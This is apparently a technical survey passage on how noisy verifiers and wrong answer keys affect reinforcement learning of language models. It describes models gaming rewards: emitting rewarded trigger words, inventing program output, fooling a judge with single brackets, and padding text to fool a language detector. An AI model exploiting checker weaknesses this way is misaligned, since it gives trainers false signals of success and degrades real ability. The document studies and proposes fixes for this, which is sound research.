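The repair works only if the trainer knows which property matters and can detect it, which is easy for a missing box and hard for a persuasive tone. The verifier's verdicts must also carry some information about whether outputs with that property are correct. If the verifier accepts every output that contains a certain word, then ρ0 = 1 and J = 0 for those outputs, and no surrogate exists.

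### Arithmetic with a faulty checker

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors on a task that has an exact checker, taken from Reasoning Gym, a library of automatically generated exercises. The model must add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and tuned the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four outputs per problem. The exact checker also scored every output, so they could track true accuracy and both error rates throughout training.

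They sorted the runs into four outcomes:

- **Ideal:** the verifier makes practically no systematic errors, and accuracy rises as it would with clean rewards.
- **Delay:** accuracy stays below the clean run but eventually reaches a similar value.
- **Plateau:** accuracy rises and then levels off well below the clean run.
- **Collapse:** accuracy eventually falls, in the worst case to the level of guessing.

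The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct on 500 new problems after training. The untrained Qwen model scored 20.6 and the untrained OLMo model 16.2.

| What the verifier does wrong | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ideal | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | Delay | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
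| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | Delay | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | Delay | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers that use the LaTeX mark for a displayed formula | Delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers that lack this mark | Delay | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right value | Plateau | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
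| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The distinction between delay and plateau is partly a matter of judgement. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers, and 500 steps are too few to tell whether that gap would have closed with more training. The plateaus lowered its score by roughly 40 points, though, and the collapse left both models far worse than before training.

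For Qwen, even the plateaus may overstate the benefit of training. The untrained model scores 53.3% when it samples at temperature 0.6 instead of 1, so part of the rise to between 64% and 69% could come from more concentrated sampling rather than better arithmetic.

The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, although the team had the resources to train that model for only 250 steps. However, the same verifier can affect models differently. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python", so that error did not harm it, but it collapsed under most of the tolerance rules that had only held back the base models.

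### How a rare error becomes a constant one

When a verifier's acceptance depends on a trigger, such as a word, its false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that contain the trigger. This rate can rise during training because the model can learn to produce the trigger more often.

Suppose 2% of outputs contain the trigger and are all wrong, and 20% of the remaining outputs are correct. The verifier accepts every triggered output and is otherwise perfect, so its false positive rate is 2.5% and its J is 0.975, which looks excellent. In a large GRPO group, every accepted output has an advantage of about 1.9, whether it is a correct sum or a triggered wrong answer. But triggered outputs are always accepted, while outputs without the trigger are accepted only 20% of the time and have an average advantage of −0.04. Training therefore makes the trigger more common until nearly every output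 contains it, and the false positive rate rises as this happens.

Learning stops once the verifier accepts almost everything. With the tolerance rules, the false positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50. Youden's index at the start of training is therefore of little use for predicting the outcome here, although it does predict the outcome for random errors.

The trigger's reward advantage over honest work is one minus the model's accuracy, so if the trigger spreads slowly, the model can become accurate first and remove that advantage. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they made the verifier accept triggered outputs only some of the time. With "python" accepted 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not end in a full collapse, and the Qwen run fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and learning was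 nearly ideal.

Some errors are also hard for the model to trigger. A verifier that accepted every output whose length fell in a certain range mostly delayed learning, and its false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, close to the length the model's answers reach under a perfect verifier. That error was easier to exploit, and accuracy levelled off lower.

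### Why "Certainly" did less harm than "python"

Both words earned a reward every time, but they changed the rest of the answer in different ways. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually worked out the sum correctly. When the rewarded word was "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave −033.054.

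Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

A*(y) is the advantage the exact checker would give output y. A pattern's conditional advantage is positive when outputs with the pattern tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative when they tend to be worse. For example, in a group of four with one correct output, a pattern that appears in the correct output and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, about 0.58.

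To test whether this number predicts the outcome, the team turned three-word phrases, or trigrams, into triggers. They drew 10,240 outputs from the untrained OLMo model and kept the purely alphabetic trigrams that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. That left 149. They trained one model for each of the 30 with a positive conditional advantage and for a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Four examples show the range of results:

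| Trigram | Share of initial outputs | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | Used the phrase at each addition step |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | Used the phrase at the first addition |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Solved the sums without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeated the prompt and gave no answer |

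"Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, but the second phrase was twice as common at the start. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, because training reinforced bad behaviour before the model had learned good behaviour. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded, because the exact part of the reward favoured outputs without them. Patterns with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were common or rare, because they appeared alongside correct answers. Accuracy then levelled off once the verifier accepted everything.

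The experiment has only one run per trigram, and 18 runs hit a four-hour limit before completing their planned 300 steps. Computing the conditional advantage also requires an exact checker for at least a sample of outputs. A trainer must already suspect the pattern, so the measure is more useful for judging a known weakness than for finding an unknown one.

### A smaller error region that did more harm

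When the right answer is 79.637, a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts any answer between about 71.7 and 87.6. Egashira and colleagues kept only the half of this kind of region above the right answer, or only the half below it. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes and had a lower initial false positive rate, but it produced worse models than the full symmetric region did, especially with OLMo.

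They suggest that a one-sided region teaches the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate. This is plausible because a model that often makes small errors gets the most reward by aiming at the middle of the accepted region. The middle is the right answer when the region is symmetric, but in a one-sided region the right answer is at the edge, where a small error in one direction loses the reward. The model therefore gets more reward by aiming too high or too low.

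### Rejecting every answer in English

In the study's most extreme false negative condition, the verifier rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Both models began by writing almost entirely in English, so the false negative rate started close to 1. It fell quickly as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than with a perfect verifier or with the format errors.

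The model still learned despite a very high false negative rate because it could earn rewards for correct answers. GRPO gives more weight to an output when it is the only one accepted in its group, so a few early successes in another language also strongly affect what the model learns. The result is only a delay if arithmetic is the sole measure. The side effects would count as damage to someone who wanted a model that answers in English or doesn't pad its text to fool a detector.

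Errors can also interact. When the team combined the English rule with the "Certainly" rule, with rejection taking priority when both applied, Qwen's learning was only delayed because it switched to Chinese and rarely used "Certainly", while OLMo collapsed completely.

### An accurate judge that the model learned to fool

These errors were artificial, and the arithmetic was simple. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar failure with a real judging model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems. A rule-based checker compared each answer with the reference, and in most runs a judging model rechecked the answers the checker had rejected.

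One of the judges was a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The team fine-tuned a copy of it on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements. On a fixed test set, the copy did better on answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. Precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The table shows the trained models' accuracy in percent. The mathematics columns average six benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is a set of very hard science questions that the team used to test models trained on WebInstruct-Verified, a collection of general science problems.

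| Verifier in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule-based checker alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With the original judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| With the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| With general-verifier, a published judge | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The mathematics figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they do not show how badly the runs with the fine-tuned judge ended. On DeepScaleR, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o, the team's trusted reference, gave the same outputs lower and lower scores. The model had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long meaningless text, and the judge accepted these answers often enough to raise the reward.

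The fixed test set could not reveal this weakness because it contained ordinary answers from another model, not single brackets. Huang and colleagues then tested the judges with 13 kinds of deliberately empty or misleading answers to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the answers that were only a symbol. A model that solves a hard problem less than 29.5% of the time would therefore earn reward more often by writing a bracket than by trying to solve it.

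That can't be the whole explanation, because the original judge accepted 23.6% of the same symbols and training with it went well. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy model was too weak to find the original judge's weaknesses. Chance could also play a part, since the results appear to come from one run per verifier.

Accurate judges do not always fail in this way. General-verifier was more accurate than the fine-tuned judge and also accepted many of the deliberate attacks, but training with it went well. The most robust judge was xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning and accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in the main kinds of attack. In training with its 3-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The final score on AIME 2024, a competition benchmark, was 21.7%, while the best score in any other run on the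 same training data was 20.4%.

### Weak test suites for code

Unit tests that miss bugs are the systematic error that most trainers of coding models will encounter. Zhang tested how they affect training, and preregistered the comparison and its criteria. Two groups of models trained on the same 250 MBPP tasks with the same seeds and computing budget. The original tests determined the reward for one group, and the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+ determined it for the other. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five seeds and 400 GRPO steps per group.

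When both groups of models were scored with extra tests on 292 held-out tasks, those trained on the better tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also stayed within this margin.

This is good evidence that the weak tests did little damage at this scale, but the 1.5-point margin was generous. Training improved the models by only about 2 points overall, so a loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of the gain. Even the upper bound of 0.75 points is about a third of the gain.

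The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the better tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded outputs that failed the extra tests and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong programs, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. That share was 68.8% before Zhang refined the rules for what counts as wrong. The other outputs failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits, so the better tests were imperfect too.

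False positives stayed at about the same share of rewarded outputs throughout this experiment, with 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share did not grow in a second preregistered run of twice the length either. Zhang attributes this to training repeatedly selecting errors the untrained model already made. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the tasks where the problem persisted. Zhang also sampled 16 programs per task before training and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

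A likely reason for the difference from the arithmetic experiments is that each weak test suite accepts different bugs, so a model can't learn one habit that exploits them all. "Python" earned reward on every sum, but a program that drops repeated values in a sorting task earns none on a task about dates.

Weak tests may have done more harm on some tasks than on others. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests were weak, the group trained on the better tests led by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 on the other 81. Zhang did this analysis after seeing the data, five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and the two other models did not clearly show the same pattern. The study is a single-author preprint that used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and it does not show what happens with stronger models and longer training.

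The evidence from larger models is more worrying but much less controlled. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025, *AceReason-Nemotron*) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. When they added problems with weak tests, including unfiltered data from an earlier public training set, test accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect the model learned to ignore corner cases or to write brute-force programs that are too slow for strict tests. Unlike a single bug, these habits carry over from task to task, which could explain why the damage was larger than in Zhang's experiment.

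The same team also added problems whose tests they could not verify or whose official solution failed the tests. Accuracy then levelled off early, and they think the model had abandoned correct algorithms that these tests rejected. Both comparisons changed the training problems as well as the verifier, and the team reports neither the error rates nor the size of the differences, so the comparisons are weak evidence about how much each kind of error harms learning.

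### Why false positives usually do more lasting harm

Without a strong KL penalty, training moves the model towards the output that the verifier is most likely to accept for each problem. A false negative lowers the reward for some correct answers. As long as the verifier still accepts another form of the correct answer, that form remains the best choice, and the errors only slow learning while the model finds it. The false negatives then disappear because the model no longer writes the answers that cause them.

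A false positive adds a wrong answer to the outputs that earn full reward. If the model can produce that answer more reliably than a correct one, giving the wrong answer earns the most reward on average. Once the model does this consistently, the verifier accepts nearly all its outputs, so the rewards no longer distinguish between them or push the model to improve. More training on the same verifier can't undo this, but Egashira and colleagues prevented collapse by using the exact checker on every other step.

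False positives tend to do more lasting harm than false negatives, but there are exceptions for both. False positives do little lasting harm when the model rarely hits them, when they earn reward less often than honest work does, or when they vary so much between tasks that the model can't form a habit of exploiting them. False negatives can do permanent harm when the verifier accepts no form of the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues give the example of a verifier that rejects every answer in one subject area. All outputs there get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

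A milder version of this can happen with answer matchers. In one case from Huang and colleagues, the stored answer was π/4 and the matcher rejected 45°. The model doesn't see the stored answer, so if some problems store angles in degrees and others in radians, no single format is always safe. This may be why their rule-based checker, which rarely accepts a wrong answer, trained worse models than the checker combined with the original judge. If the false negatives had only delayed learning, the 2.3-point gap on DeepScaleR should have closed with more training, but it did not.

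## Training on wrong reference answers

An answer matcher can work perfectly and still reward mistakes, because the stored reference answer, or key, can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, puts the share of wrong reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, at 11%. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training problems from BIRD, a data set that asks for SQL database queries, and had to correct 62% of them.

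### One prompt with a wrong key

If the key for a prompt is wrong, an exact matcher rejects every correct answer, so ρ1 is 1 for that prompt. It also accepts one particular wrong answer every time. Let h be the share of the model's wrong outputs that give this answer. Then ρ0 = h, and

J = 1 − h − 1 = −h

J is negative if the model ever gives the answer in the key, and zero if it never does.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, gives the wrong answer in the key 20% of the time, and gives other wrong answers 30% of the time. Then h is 0.4 and J is −0.4. If 10% of the prompts in a data set have keys like this and the rest have correct keys, the whole data set has ρ0 = 0.04, ρ1 = 0.1 and J = 0.86. That average is high, but J is −0.4 on the prompts with wrong keys and 1 on the rest.

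In a GRPO group of ten outputs from this model, five are correct, two match the wrong key and three are wrong in other ways. With the right key, each correct output would have an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. With the wrong key, the two matching outputs have an advantage of 2 and all the others, including the five correct ones, have −0.5. Sampling more outputs evens out randomly flipped rewards but not this error, which recurs in every sample and on every pass through the data.

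### Unmatched keys and plausible keys

The damage from a wrong reference answer depends on whether the model produces that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference answer inactive if the model has no chance of producing it and active otherwise.

The effect of a wrong reference answer depends on how often the model's outputs match it. If each output matches with probability 0.001, a group of 16 outputs contains a match only 1.6% of the time. In all other groups every reward is 0, so the prompt contributes no update. If the wrong answer is a common mistake that the model makes 20% of the time, 97% of groups contain a match, and training reinforces the mistake.

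The two kinds of key lead to different predictions as the share of bad keys, ε, grows:

- If the model never matches the wrong keys, J for the data set is 1 − ε. The wrong keys waste prompts, but the remaining prompts still push in the right direction. Accuracy should fall slowly and never drop below that of the untrained model.
- If the wrong keys are plausible, J is 1 − ε(1 + h), which reaches zero at ε = 1/(1 + h). With h = 0.4, that is 71%. The threshold falls during training, because h rises as the model learns the wrong answers.

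Yang and colleagues tested both cases by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For unmatched keys, they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For plausible keys, they used wrong answers from the model's outputs during training. The accuracy columns show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%. The J columns show values from the formulas above, with h = 0.4 as an illustration.

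| Share of wrong keys | J, unmatched | J, plausible | Accuracy, unmatched | Accuracy, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.26 | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The results broadly fit this account. Wrong keys made the model worse than before training only when they were plausible and a large majority. Accuracy with unmatched keys levels off at about 36%, probably because this model reaches that level with almost no supervision. A method that uses no keys and rewards agreement with the model's most common answer scored 36.9%. Taking the plausible keys from the model's current outputs is harsher than most real errors, because a fixed wrong key sometimes matches none of the model's answers.

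Wrong reference answers can harm training even when they look random. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a test in which researchers altered correct answers by adding or subtracting numbers up to 10 or changing the sign. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers altered. With 90% altered, about 120 correct answers remained, yet the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct answer. The altered answers must therefore have harmed training, not just failed to help it. Many were close to the right answer, so the model may have matched some of them by making small mistakes.

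### Zhu and Kang's experiments

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on problems from DeepScaleR. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt, used no KL penalty, and ran three passes over the data, about 600 updates. They used the model's own wrong answers as the wrong reference answers, taking them from a data set that an earlier team had built.

They first checked whether those answers were wrong, and found that eight in a random sample of 20 were correct. They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 judge the remaining cases. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Some of the removed answers were valid but missing from the original data set, and others were correct but in a form that the checker did not recognize. A manual check of 100 of the final judgements found no errors,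 which implies that the judge's error rate is below about 3%.

Compared with training on correct keys, training on these wrong keys lowered scores by 9.0 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. The drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The model trained only on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

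The model trained on wrong reference answers still beat the untrained model when each gave a single answer, but fell up to 6.1 points behind when the benchmark counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct reference answers. This would be expected if training reinforced the model's existing mistakes, since it already gave those wrong answers often.

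*Noisy Data Breaks RLVR*, a page from Bridgewater AIA Labs, reports the same work as Zhu and Kang's paper, so it is not independent confirmation. The page links to the paper, and Kang is affiliated with the lab, which is part of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. The page's main figure, a 9% average drop across five benchmarks, comes from the paper's experiments.

Zhu and Kang also tried random integers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though they stopped this run after two passes. The drop is surprising because the model should rarely match random integers, so training should have had little effect.

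A likely reason is that rare matches matter when there is no other signal. Any integer in the range matches a random key with probability 0.001, whether or not it solves the problem, while a fraction never matches. A batch of 64 prompts with 16 outputs each contains about one match at most. That output gets an advantage of √15, about 3.9, and determines nearly the whole update. An optimizer such as AdamW would still turn that update into a step of ordinary size. Over many batches, this favours guessing integers over solving problems. The problem did not arise with the unmatched keys of Yang and colleagues because the model almost never wrote those strings and their data always included some correct keys.

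### The earlier claim of a five-point loss

Zhu and Kang dispute a result in *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), who built the original set of wrong keys. Shao's team sampled 64 answers per problem from the untrained model, took the most common one as the key, and kept only the problems where it was wrong. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these keys raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 24.1 points, from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for correct keys. This 5-point difference is the source of the claim that training on fully incorrect answers lowers accuracy by about 5% relative to training on correct ones.

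Zhu and Kang attribute the discrepancy to correct answers among the supposedly wrong keys, but these probably account for only part of it. Their results imply a loss of roughly 0.09 points for each additional 1% of wrong keys. A set with 16.4% correct keys should therefore lose about 1.5 points less than one with none, but the two estimates for MATH-500 differ by 4 points. If 40% of the keys had been correct, as in the first sample of 20, the correct keys would explain nearly all of the difference. A run on the original keys in the new setup would have settled the question, but Zhu and Kang do not report one.

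When accuracy was measured may also matter. Shao and colleagues reported it after 300 updates. Zhu and Kang's run on wrong reference answers peaked at around 200 updates and then declined, while their run on correct ones kept improving until about 600. However, the two teams' updates may not cover the same amount of data, and Zhu and Kang say they kept the number of passes the same.

In the same experiments, completely random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, and correct keys raised it by only 7.7 points more. The five-point loss from wrong keys was therefore about two thirds of the advantage that correct keys had over random rewards. In the revised abstract of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping step, which can amplify habits from pretraining, such as this model's habit of writing out Python code while reasoning. They warn that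 these gains need not reflect real improvements in ability, and the same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

The results also depend on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct keys had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports large changes on MATH-500 after training on such rewards but only marginal gains on LiveMathBench, and attributes the difference to memorized benchmark questions. Testing only on MATH-500 can therefore make wrong keys look less harmful than they are.

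### Why a few wrong keys do limited damage

A modest share of plausible but wrong reference answers is not very harmful, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. All prompts share the model's parameters, and at batch sizes of 64 or more, a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong reference answer therefore has little effect on its own prompt, and matters mainly if the errors on many prompts push the parameters in the same direction.

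One test of this used answer keys set by majority vote, so a wrong key was always the model's most common answer. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 prompts. The update still increased the expected reward for correct answers on 82% of those prompts, because the other prompts outweighed the wrong keys. On all five models tested, the average update with majority-vote keys pointed in the same direction as with correct keys, within the margin of error.

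This is consistent with Zhu and Kang's results for fully wrong data, which has no correct keys to outweigh the errors. The result also describes single updates. Over full training runs, Wilson and colleagues still found that correct keys led to higher final accuracy on held-out problems. They expect problems when many prompts share a misconception or when training repeats the same prompts until their errors accumulate. Yang and colleagues trained on only 800 problems over many passes, which may be why even 10% plausible wrong keys left their model 6 points behind the one with unmatched keys.

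### What a correction can do

A correction that uses one average noise rate treats all prompts the same, so it can't reverse the update on prompts whose reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction, set to the true noise rate, on data where 50% of the reference answers were wrong. With ρ1 = 0.5, a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference gets a weight of 0.5, and the correct answer gets −0.5.

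The correction and four other GRPO variants, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, did no better overall than ordinary GRPO. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than GRPO trained on correct reference answers.

The same happened with real errors. Zhu and Kang trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the 600 BIRD problems, using either the original or the corrected answer keys. Models trained on the original keys scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected keys. With the forward correction, set to the true error rate of 62%, they still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower, and one did significantly worse than without the correction.

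Even knowing the exact error rates for each prompt would not be enough to compute a useful reward. In the earlier example with ρ0 = 0.4 and ρ1 = 1, the surrogate reward is −1.5 for an acceptance and 1 for a rejection. Correct outputs earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0 on average, as required. But the matcher accepts only the wrong answer in the key, so every other answer earns 1, whether or not it is correct.

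An estimate of whether each key is right can still justify dropping or relabelling the prompt. Suppose a key is right with probability c, and training on it brings a benefit b if it is right and damage d if it is wrong. The prompt is worth keeping only if c·b is greater than (1 − c)·d. Dropping a prompt removes a harmful update when its key is plausible but wrong. If no response matches the key, the prompt's groups contribute nothing to the update, so dropping it does little more than save computation.

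*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives evidence for dropping examples with wrong reference answers. A model trained on its own majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, but masking the wrong answers kept its performance stable. The experiment used the true answers to decide what to mask, so it shows the benefit of dropping examples when the wrong answers are identified perfectly.

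Yang and colleagues tested Online Label Refinement, a method that corrects reference answers without access to the true ones. After five passes over the data, it replaces a reference answer with the model's majority answer if the share of outputs giving the majority answer has been rising and the current majority answer matches the most frequent one from earlier passes. In the run where 50% of the reference answers were plausible but wrong, over 90% of the majority answers that met both conditions were correct.

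Relabelling raised average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 points with unmatched keys and 3.9 with plausible ones. With 50% of keys wrong, the gains were 8.8 and 6.4 points respectively. When 90% of keys were wrong but plausible, relabelling added 3.4 points, which only brought the model back to about its level before training. The gains vary irregularly with the share of wrong keys, so each figure may be off by a few points. With 4,000 problems and 50% of keys wrong, relabelling added 5.6 points with unmatched keys and 3.6 with plausible ones.

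A poor estimate of which keys are wrong can be worse than none. Yang and colleagues also tried a standard method from classification that keeps the examples with the lowest loss. When 50% of the keys were plausible but wrong, it reduced accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all outputs in a group got the same reward, which is weak evidence that the key is correct.

Estimates based on the model's own answers can also be unreliable. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled each problem 64 times and found that very frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong, while answers of middling frequency could be either. The keys that Shao and colleagues built are even harder to correct, because each is the model's most common answer and is wrong. Relabelling by majority vote would keep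 such a key until the model's most common answer changed. Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument excludes this case by assuming that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong key. Finding such errors requires a source that doesn't share the model's mistakes, such as a stronger model or a human check.

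## Choosing between correcting rewards and repairing the verifier

A trainer with a fixed budget can spend it on more samples, a better verifier, trusted checks of some outputs, or cleaner prompts. The best choice depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are random, systematic, or caused by wrong reference answers. The trainer can find out which by auditing a few hundred outputs before training.

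### Diagnosing the errors

To audit the verifier, the trainer samples outputs from the untrained model, some that the verifier accepted and some that it rejected. A trusted checker, which can be a person, a much stronger model or a far larger test suite, then labels them. The trainer must also decide what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

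Calculating the false negative rate ρ1 from the share of rejected outputs that are correct also requires the checker's acceptance rate. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker had rejected on a large set of mathematics problems were correct. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, this implies a ρ1 of 20% when it accepts 60% of all outputs, and 61% when it accepts 20%.

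To test for random errors, the trainer reruns the verifier on outputs that the verifier scored incorrectly. A judge that errs at random 20% of the time will repeat only about one in five of its mistakes. If it repeats nearly all of them, they are systematic or come from the reference answers. A rule-based checker always repeats its mistakes, so rerunning is useful only for judge models and flaky tests.

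To test for systematic errors, the trainer compares error rates across answer formats, lengths and problem types. It also helps to submit empty answers and single symbols, which exposed the weak judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments. For code, the trainer can run a stronger test suite on programs written by the untrained model, as Zhang did.

To test for wrong reference answers, a stronger model or a person can solve a sample of prompts without seeing the stored answers. Prompts on which the verifier rejects every output are a good place to start. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks built from real GitHub issues. The model sees the issue, and hidden tests decide the reward. Some of these tests require details that the issue doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of a warning, so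 they reject correct fixes, much as a verifier with a wrong reference answer rejects correct answers.

The audit counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that a language model had written and judged reasonable. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks had a faulty test. In a training set of 512 tasks, 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved in eight attempts had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

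### Matching the remedy to the error

Wrong reference answers and repeated false positives should be fixed first, because more training on them can teach the wrong behaviour. False negatives usually only delay learning, and random errors slow it. The table lists the main options.

| What the audit finds | Remedy | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, J well above 0 | More outputs per prompt, or several verdicts per output | About twice the outputs at J = 0.7, and more on hard prompts | Learning still takes longer |
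| Error rates that differ between identifiable types of prompt or output | Correction with measured rates | An audit of each type | It amplifies noise and needs a property the trainer can detect |
| Many correct answers rejected | Another verifier for the rejections | 6% overhead for TinyV | It can add false positives |
| Repeated false positives on many tasks | A better verifier or stronger tests | Work on every task | New tests may catch only some of the errors |
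| Repeated false positives, with no affordable better verifier | Trusted checks on some outputs | A trusted verdict for each checked output | The model may keep the bad habit |
| Wrong reference answers | Relabelling or dropping prompts | A trusted solution for each suspect prompt | Dropping only unsolved prompts misses the most harmful ones |

If errors are random, the trainer can estimate how many more outputs are needed. When a share p of outputs is correct and the verifier accepts a share μ, estimating the update as precisely as with a perfect verifier takes roughly

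μ(1 − μ) / [ J² · p(1 − p) ]

times as many outputs. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, this is 2.0 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and 5.0 for one it gets right 5% of the time.

Repeating the verdict can take fewer resources. If the same verifier judges each output three times with independent errors, and the majority verdict is used, ρ0 falls to 0.028 and ρ1 to 0.104. J rises to 0.87, and the medium prompt needs only 1.3 times as many outputs. This is worthwhile when a verdict takes far fewer resources than an output, but it doesn't help with errors the verifier repeats each time.

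A correction with constant error rates adds little here because it only rescales a binary reward. The audit needed for a correction is worthwhile when the correction can change the direction of the update, for example when the error rates differ between known types of prompt or the reward has several levels. Cai and colleagues got better results from their forward correction than from appeals alone, but their method also changed other parts of GRPO.

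### Combining two verifiers

Suppose verifier A has ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, verifier B has ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1, and their errors are independent given whether the output is correct. If both must accept, a wrong output passes with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and a correct one fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If one acceptance is enough, these probabilities swap. J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is 0.70 under both rules, the same as for each verifier alone, so the choice of rule only changes which error is more common.

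Verifiers often make the same mistakes, for example when two judging models were trained on similar text. In the table, "shared" means that the more accurate verifier makes an error of that type only when the other verifier does too.

| Relation between the errors | Both must accept: ρ0, ρ1, J | Either can accept: ρ0, ρ1, J |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.02, 0.28, 0.70 | 0.28, 0.02, 0.70 |
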